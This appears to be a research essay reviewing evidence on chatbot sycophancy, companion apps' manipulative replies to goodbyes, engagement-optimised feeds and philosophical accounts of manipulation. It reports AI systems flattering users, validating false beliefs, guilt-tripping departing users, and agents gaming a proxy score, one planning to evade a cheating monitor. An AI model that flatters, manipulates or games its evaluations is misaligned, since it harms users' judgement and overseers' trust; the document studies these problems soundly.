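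Across the tests, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit comment explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

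The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict, so a model that guessed at random would have cleared half the posters. The test also included only posters whom the community had blamed, so its results could reflect poor moral judgement in general rather than a bias towards the user. The comparison on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice is better evidence because people and models answered the same questions. The models' endorsement rate on those requests was 48% higher than people's.

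A third test used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that took an explicit stand, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The typical model took a stand in about 1,400 replies, so it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. The researchers left out neutral and implicitly approving replies because human annotators couldn't classify them reliably. They report that models still endorse far more than humans do under other ways of counting those replies.

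The team ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the results don't cover the leading chatbots of late 2026.

To see how users respond to such behaviour in practice, one needs real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had other Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. They looked for three risks, which they group under the name "disempowerment potential":

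- The user may come to believe something false.
- The user may hand moral judgements over to the chatbot.
- The user may let the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude might confirm a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and Claude rarely made up false claims itself. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

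The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice, or accepted its moral judgement, in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me" after sending messages that Claude had drafted.

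This is what we would expect if approval fails mainly because users lack information. People give a conversation a low rating once they see that it went wrong, but a person who has accepted a false belief has no reason to do so. However, the contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret will tend to give lower ratings. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

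Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass this bias on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, in which the model takes over the user's judgement, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best of N, where a larger N means more optimisation pressure. The share of disempowering replies changed little as N grew, so this preference model neither reproduced users' apparent taste for them nor corrected for it.

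Companion apps offer friendship or romance instead of general assistance, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). In earlier data from three chatbots, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, which gives an app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

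The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye message, and two people judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, which shows that an app can let users leave without pressure.

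The audit shows what the apps' chatbots wrote, but not why. A company might have trained its model to prolong conversations. But the model could also have learned to write this way from romantic fiction, or a character's creator might have made the character needy. Only the companies' training records could show whether optimising for engagement caused the behaviour.

### What experiments show about the effects

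Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

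The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
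| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Neither a warm, human tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI changed how far the replies swayed them. Sycophantic replies also made participants trust the adviser more, and many called the sycophantic chatbot fair or objective.

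In the imagined disputes, replies that led people further from the Reddit verdict also earned better ratings. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward worse advice. The real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody established who was at fault. The disapproving chatbot condemned people whatever they had done, so some of those it persuaded to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

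The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings could come from participants disliking condemnation rather than liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues say neutral replies were hard to write because readers often took them as approval. A third reply that sympathised with the person while explaining the other side's view would make a useful comparison. If participants rated it as highly as the sycophantic one, developers could train on approval with less risk.

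De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments on the goodbye tactics. In one, they asked 1,161 people to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

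| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

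Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply, but enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led some people to reply to the pushier messages. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. An app that counted messages would record all these replies as engagement.

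The most effective tactic was the one that gave people no extra reason to quit. Users may therefore abandon an app over crude pressure but tolerate subtler tactics, and a company that optimised for both session length and retention would tend to keep the subtler ones. The effects were small, adding less than a minute and a half. Participants had also said goodbye because the study told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than ordinary users.

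Neither set of experiments followed people for longer than one conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

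People who used the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But the trial didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that used no chatbot, it's impossible to tell whether ChatGPT contributed.

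The random assignment does show that design affected use. Participants spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. At equal levels of use, however, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those with text. This counts against assuming that a more engaging chatbot must create more dependence. But the voices increased use, so this comparison leaves out any harm the extra time did.

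Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, close to the required minimum, so few of them talked to a chatbot for hours. A stronger test would recruit heavy users and pay a random half of them to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media.

### Developers' aims and attempts to reduce sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because sycophancy makes people more likely to come back. The GPT-4o episode is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked. OpenAI says its goal is for ChatGPT to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in 2025.

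OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care for the user. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of that. A chatbot may therefore disappoint someone who seeks agreement but would, on reflection, prefer the truth.

Neither statement makes time spent in the app a goal. But outsiders can't tell from a published aim how much weight each reward signal has, and OpenAI did look at usage patterns in the A/B tests it described in 2025. Outsiders can more easily check whether the resulting models are sycophantic.

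Research suggests that developers can reduce some forms of sycophancy when they measure it directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to find training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about half an hour at a time, and checked its scores on several public tests. For sycophancy, the model was Qwen3.5-2B, and the tests measured whether it still answered truthfully when a user stated a mistaken belief.

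For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed, then combined these shares using a geometric mean. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, and one that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. This made it harder to succeed by overfitting to a single test. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

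For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. Nearly all the sycophancy methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. In two runs that the researchers used to examine their set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy, which left most of the problem unsolved.

In a separate trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in a simulated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. These are combined scores, so they don't show how sycophantic either version is.

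The agents were themselves scored on a proxy, and some tried to game it. A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but one agent planned to imitate the format of the sycophancy test in its training data and vary the wording enough to avoid detection. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best involved cheating.

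Their definition of sycophancy is also narrower than Cheng and colleagues'. A model can learn to insist on the right capital of France and still tell users that they were right to quarrel with their sister, a question with no verifiable answer. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company that reduced sycophancy this way and then resumed training on thumbs-ups might bring it back.

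## Whether this counts as exploiting a weakness

Experiments can show that people use an app for longer than they planned, but whether the app exploited them depends partly on what the word means. Suppose Dana opens a video app for ten minutes of comedy clips before bed and puts her phone down an hour later. The app ranks clips by predicted watch time. A critic might argue:

1. On reflection, Dana would not endorse the extra fifty minutes.
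2. The app kept her watching through a predictable pattern in her behaviour, which is that she rarely stops once the next clip has started.
3. The company gained from the extra time.
4. Anyone who gains from such a pattern, at the expense of what the person endorses, exploits a weakness.
5. Therefore the company exploited a weakness of Dana's.

Few people would dispute that the company gained. But some philosophers think exploitation also requires intent, and some economists doubt that Dana's reflective judgement should be decisive.

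### Whether anyone has to intend it

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. It also requires the manipulator to act intentionally. An engineer who studied Dana's bedtime habits and secretly picked clips to keep her awake would meet this definition. But the ranking program only estimated how long she would watch each clip. On this account, if nobody intended to keep Dana up, then nobody manipulated her, however much she regrets the evening.

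One reply is that the company did have the necessary intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, much as negligence depends on what harm someone could have foreseen. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that human manipulators need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. If the company had no reason to think that viewers regretted long sessions, it made an honest mistake, like the host who refilled the potato chips. But if it learned of the regret from its own surveys and kept the ranking anyway, it was at least reckless.

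Another reply attributes intent to the software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible. One definition they review, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Dana's app could have shown other clips, it records watch time, it predicts how long she will watch each clip, and training rewards it for watch time. So it arguably intends her to watch the next clip. But it has no estimate of when she planned to stop, so it doesn't intend her to watch past that point.

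A definition can also leave intent out. Carroll and colleagues describe one that Zachary Kenton and colleagues wrote for language models. Its criteria are whether the person's response benefits the system and whether the influence does certain kinds of harm, such as bypassing rational deliberation. Lerman likewise describes the misalignment between feeds and their users as functional rather than intended, because the systems work as designed. Accounts like these rely mostly on the system's incentives where others rely on intent. A system has an incentive to influence Dana if doing so raises its reward in training.

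Carroll and colleagues object that an incentive alone isn't enough, because a system may never learn to act on it. They also worry that a definition without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful action that a system takes once while trying actions at random.

The way ranking systems learn suggests that unplanned behaviour need not be accidental. The app might show Dana one irresistible clip by chance, but if it keeps showing her such clips because training rewarded the watch time they produced, the behaviour is systematic. Biologists say that a parasite exploits its host without supposing that the parasite has a plan, and the critic needs only this sense of the word. Whether the company is to blame is a further question, and the answer depends partly on what it knew.

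### Whether the influence has to be hidden

Dana probably knows what autoplay does and that the app is designed to keep her watching. She doesn't know that the app picked a particular clip because people like her tend to keep watching when it comes on. So whether the influence was hidden depends on what she needs to know. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it is running, and that it is unclear which of these matters.

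Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, reject the requirement that manipulation be hidden. In their view, it is enough to undermine someone's decision-making in order to change what they do, for instance by preying on emotions, passing whims or cognitive biases. Casinos conceal the time by leaving clocks out of their gaming rooms, but many biases work just as well on people who know about them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as another example of manipulation that the target can see.

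Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it, and coerced if they don't. Dana fits neither description if she spends the hour thinking that she ought to stop. She hasn't assented, but she could put the phone down at any moment, so she hasn't been coerced either, at least if coercion means leaving a person only one acceptable option. Benn and Lazar's account handles this case better, and the case is probably common.

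### How serious the wrong is

"Exploit" can mean making use of a weakness or treating a person unfairly, and the critic's argument establishes only the first. Benn and Lazar use the second sense, defining exploitation as one party to a seemingly voluntary agreement intentionally using a large advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms the other would never have accepted on a more equal footing.

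They apply this to the exchange of personal data for free services and conclude that individual users have a weak complaint, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. They compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a valuable jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates of every piece, and sell to a collector who must do a lot of work to assemble it. Users as a group have a stronger complaint, because together they create something very valuable, and if they could coordinate they would demand more of the proceeds and more control. Neither complaint depends on Dana lacking self-control, and she could fairly object to the terms even if she were delighted with every clip.

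Benn and Lazar also think that most online manipulation of individuals is a minor wrong. They hold that manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads the person to choose a much worse option than they otherwise would have. By this standard, keeping someone up late one night is a very minor wrong. They argue that addictive feeds are presumably not much more manipulative than video games, although platforms may know enough about their users to use the same tendencies more effectively.

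*Manipulation and the AI Act* counts even a missed chance to do the laundry as a harm, and says such losses can add up to years. If Dana ran over by fifty minutes every night, she would lose about 304 hours a year.

A small effect on each person can also be large across a population. If a new ranking made one viewer in a hundred stay fifty minutes longer, an app with 100 million nightly viewers would gain about 830,000 hours a night. Benn and Lazar call this kind of influence "stochastic manipulation", because it is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but reliably shifts a group's. They worry mainly about the power this gives the few people who control the system, especially in politics, rather than about the time viewers lose.

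### The case for Dana's reflective judgement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about which desires to have. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes acts against her second-order desire when she lights one. Building on this idea in *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that living authentically partly means acting on desires one endorses, so Dana's fifty minutes of watching are less fully her own if she wishes she weren't the kind of person who does it.

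Watch time can't show which desires those are. Brown lists six possible reasons why someone skipped one video and watched another for twelve seconds, including that they enjoyed the second video, hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them.

Brown concludes that such systems cause people to act against their second-order desires "by design". This overstates the case, because ranking by watch time will often serve viewers well if they endorse most of what they watch. People's willingness to act on their reflective judgement is stronger evidence for taking it seriously. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants gave up money to keep a tool that limited their future use.

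### Doubts about an inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people have the underlying preferences that this approach requires. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control. The objection, applied to Dana, runs:

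1. To call the extra fifty minutes a mistake, we need to know what Dana would have chosen if her reasoning had been free of lapses.
2. This gives a single answer only if flawless reasoning would lead her to the same choice however the situation was presented.
3. Nothing guarantees that it would.
4. So there may be no true preference for the extra fifty minutes to violate.

They use a thought experiment to defend the claim that nothing guarantees a single answer. In a cafeteria, Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may not settle which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error by following his inclination, so he too may take whichever is nearer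 the front.

Infante and colleagues also describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack to eat a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch. The time of day when they chose is no reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from this which choice was right. It is also hard to tell which of Dana's judgements is right. She made her plan before she saw any clips, enjoyed herself while watching, and judged the evening the next morning when she was tired. Each judgement depends on the state she was in, and she may have undervalued the fun when she was tired as much as she undervalued sleep while she was watching.

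We also can't simply rely on system 2, or reflective thinking, to decide what counts as a weakness. Infante and colleagues argue that if reflective thinking evolved later, to support older automatic processes, there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

They partly acknowledge the objection's limits. They accept that someone who pays more for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, and that a model with two conflicting selves may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. If Dana has set a bedtime limit every week for a year and overridden it every time, nobody has to reconstruct a hidden preference, because she has tried to act on it. The objection is much stronger when a researcher infers from a single long evening that she must have wanted to stop.

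Other defenders use a less demanding idea of true preference. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends it using structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, without assuming a flawless reasoner inside her. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) argues that economists can keep the idea of true preferences even if some depend on context. For example, Dana might truly want an hour of comedy on Fridays and ten minutes on Mondays.

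### Paternalism and respectable answers

Appeals to a person's better judgement can also become an excuse to overrule them. If a company decided that Dana really prefers documentaries and removed her comedy, she could fairly object that the choice was hers. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether economists can avoid this kind of paternalism when measuring the welfare of people whose choices are inconsistent.

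But the existing ranking doesn't simply leave the decision to her. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who devised the cafeteria example, point out that the director has to put something at the front of the counter. An app also has to play something next, and if it chooses by watch time, it relies on the company's interpretation of her behaviour. The charge of paternalism is strongest against designs that override what people ask for. It has little force against a limit Dana sets for herself, and none against merely saying that she has a self-control problem.

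People's statements about themselves can be unreliable too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper on language models that borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers. Dana may tell a survey that she regrets the hour because she thinks a sensible adult should. A limit that requires her to give something up is better evidence than a complaint, though it isn't conclusive, since people also pay for gym memberships that they never use.

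### When appealing to impulse is harmless

Appealing to automatic reactions isn't always exploitation. Comedians rely on laughter, which people don't choose, without exploiting their audiences. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar problem for Kenton and colleagues' definition, which might wrongly count a story that plays on the emotions as harmful.

Suppose Dana is glad the next morning that she stayed for the whole hour. On Brown's account nothing has gone wrong, because Dana endorses what she did. Benn and Lazar would have little objection, since she ended up no worse off. The same is true of a rational addict, who foresees the habit and accepts it. But if someone at the company had secretly steered Dana, Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation, because they object to people losing control of their own decisions even when the result is good. The critic's argument fails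 in this case, since it depends on Dana not endorsing the time she spent.

Another test is whether Dana would have been better off without the app's influence, but the answer depends on what she would have done instead. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of how their habits have changed. Dana's approval at both times would be good evidence that the app's influence is harmless to her.

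Her original plan doesn't automatically take priority if the two answers conflict. Brown argues that recommendations can teach people things about themselves, and gives the example of BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting lesbian and bisexual stories and music. Dana might learn from an hour of clips that she loves stand-up and wants to try it. But Brown also warns that people can misread an unexplained recommendation. Dana might conclude that she has a passion for stand-up when the app was only showing her what is popular in her neighbourhood.

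### When the metric becomes the goal

Suppose Dana does take up comedy and posts her own clips. At first she wants to make her friends laugh and to say something true about her family. The app shows her a view count for every joke. A year later she says she wants more views, and she drops any joke that gets few, including the ones her friends loved.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and begins to act on that version instead. His examples include people who join Twitter to talk to others and end up chasing likes and retweets.

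Value capture blurs the distinction between proxy and goal. Dana once used views as a proxy for good comedy, and she could see the two differ whenever a weak joke did well. Now she wants views for themselves, so the view count matches her goal exactly, even though it measures comedy no better than before. Her behaviour, her survey answers and her second-order desires all agree, so a test that compares them would not detect a problem.

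Nguyen's objection is that Dana has outsourced deciding what matters to her, and adopted a standard that nobody fitted to her life. But people also change their values for good reasons, and a runner who comes to care about her times may be happier for it. Telling the difference requires knowing how the change came about. Dana has kept her own judgement if she can explain why views matter to her and would stop pursuing them if they made her comedy worse. If she can no longer say what the views were for, the view count has probably replaced her judgement.

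### What each account would count as evidence

| Account | What it would have to establish | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Someone meant to influence viewers in a way they couldn't see | Internal documents, and a trial that tells some viewers why the app chose each clip |
| Undermined decisions (Benn and Lazar) | The app works on lapses in decision-making, even if viewers know it | A trial of the same feature with and without limits that viewers set themselves |
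| Learning without intent | The app keeps certain clips or features because they stop people leaving | Training objectives and records of which changes passed A/B tests |
| Second-order desires (Brown) | Viewers don't endorse the extra time | The same people's answers before a session, just after it and weeks later |
| Doubts about true preferences (Infante and colleagues) | Viewers have tried to stop, without a researcher deciding that they should | Repeated failed attempts to cut down |
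| Value capture (Nguyen) | A metric has replaced a richer goal | Interviews about what people value, before they join and years later |

Outside researchers can collect most of the evidence about preferences, but intent is harder to study because company records are private. According to a leaked Facebook strategy document that Brown discusses, the company could work out from young people's posts and activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". If staff used this information to time advertisements, that would be targeting in Susser and colleagues' sense, but it would not show that anyone intended the feed to keep people like Dana up at night.

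## Whether other signals and designs prevent the harm

A company that didn't want to keep Dana up at night would still have to rank her videos by some measure. It could ask her what she thought of them, track whether she comes back, rank for a different goal or let her set the rules. Neth's theoretical advice was to use the best proxy available and stop optimising for it once results on the real goal start to get worse, which works only if someone can tell that they are getting worse.

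### Asking people what they thought

YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos and has trained a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. Facebook asks whether a post was worth the reader's time, and Instagram asks whether a reel was entertaining or funny. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* were already using predicted survey answers.

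Likes and "not interested" clicks come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, whereas a platform can survey people chosen at random. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Surveys can also show where engagement stops being a good sign. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that people were less likely to call posts with very high reach "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to call them bad for it, especially posts in the top 1–2% by reach. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's thick-tailed discrepancy would produce roughly this pattern. But reach isn't the same as predicted engagement, and a post can be bad for the world without being bad for its reader.

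The main weakness of surveys is that platforms have to predict most of the answers, because most people never answer a survey about most posts. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the actual answers. If both follow bell curves, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would score only about 0.5 standard deviations above average in actual answers, compared with about 2.7 if the predictions were perfect. The prediction models also use engagement data as an input, so they may predict that people will find a post worthwhile partly because it holds their attention.

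Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. Participants in the workshop said that "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. This may be why YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try out questions until one gives the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That choice may have been sensible, but it means the survey wasn't an independent check on those measures.

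People may also sincerely ask for things that make a feed worse in other ways. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline, for example, removed mostly posts from the other side.

### Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook reasoned that talking with friends does people more good than passively watching videos. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result of the change.

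Facebook couldn't observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted interactions and gave more weight to those that took effort. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, adjusted for how close the people were. If a reader has a 30% chance of liking a friend's baby photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it, the photo would score 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A post attacking a politician, with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a substantial comment, would score 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.15.

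People argue at length with strangers as well as with friends, and publishers and politicians soon noticed what the new ranking rewarded. The same documents describe a Polish party whose social media team said the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team had an interest in blaming Facebook, and no experiment compared parties under the two rankings. But it is hard to see why a party would invent that particular effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant's account of adversarial failure predicts that creators will adapt to a metric.

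The benefits to users were small. In a 2018 test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users of the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Because these tests compared people on the same platform, both groups saw the changes in what politicians posted, and the tests would not have detected most of the harm from those changes.

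MSI misfired because it replaced one kind of engagement with another. Comments were a reasonable sign of friendly conversation until people started trying to provoke them. Facebook later undid part of the change. The Washington Post reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, after which its data scientists found less misinformation and no fall in activity. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

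### Watching whether people come back

*System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, proposes inferring what users value from when they come back instead of from what they click, because a return visit gives them another chance to decide on reflection. In their model, everything a person watches raises the chance of another visit. Content that gives instant gratification raises it sharply but briefly, while useful content has a lasting effect. Given enough data, the system can tell the two apart by how quickly their effects fade.

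Suppose a gossip clip adds 0.5 visits the next day, and the effect halves each day after that. A good cookery lesson adds 0.1 visits the next day, but its effect shrinks by only 5% a day.

| Extra visits after | Gossip clip | Cookery lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 7 days | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 14 days | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| In the long run | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A seven-day test would favour the gossip clip, and only after about two weeks does the lesson catch up.

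Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data from a model built on the assumption that impulses fade quickly, but real habits may not. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, part of the fall in use persisted between three and six weeks after the payments stopped, so the habit of using an app can evidently last for weeks. A system that treats continued return visits as proof of value would count a persistent bad habit as a success.

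Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small amount of extra data to find out what kind of content a platform has before deciding how far to trust engagement. One method is to ask people how worthwhile a session was and compare their answers with how long it lasted. The table applies their formula to two feeds in which an item is worth 3, the time it takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere, and the span is 0.8.

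| Session length (items) | Average utility, moreishness 0.2 | Average utility, moreishness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 19.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 39.0 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 59.0 | −5.7 |

A long session on the first feed usually means that the user wanted a lot, whereas on the second it usually means that the user got stuck, so satisfaction on the second feed peaks at around nine items and then falls. The platform can detect this without knowing any of the numbers in the model.

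But the test misses milder cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that satisfaction eventually falls with session length if moreishness exceeds the span, and eventually rises if it is lower. With a span of 0.9 and moreishness of 0.8, the longest sessions are the most worthwhile, yet users still watch an average of four items they don't want.

They also suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing it with how much they spent. The gap measures moreishness, but a company shouldn't simply minimise it, because a feed too dull for anyone to open would also produce no regret. If turning on autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. It would also be a bad sign if a growing number of people chose to add break reminders. Both of these inferences depend on the designer being right about how autoplay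 or a reminder affects people, which engagement data can't confirm.

### Ranking for less hostility

Other remedies change the goal instead of trying to measure the same one better. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of over those that one side loves. In an internal Facebook study from 2020, comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience were more respectful and helpful than those that drew it from one side. X's Community Notes, which add context to posts, work on a similar principle.

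In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed what X users saw without the company's help. Their browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as polarising if it expressed at least four. In the summer of 2024, a few months before the American presidential election, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them.

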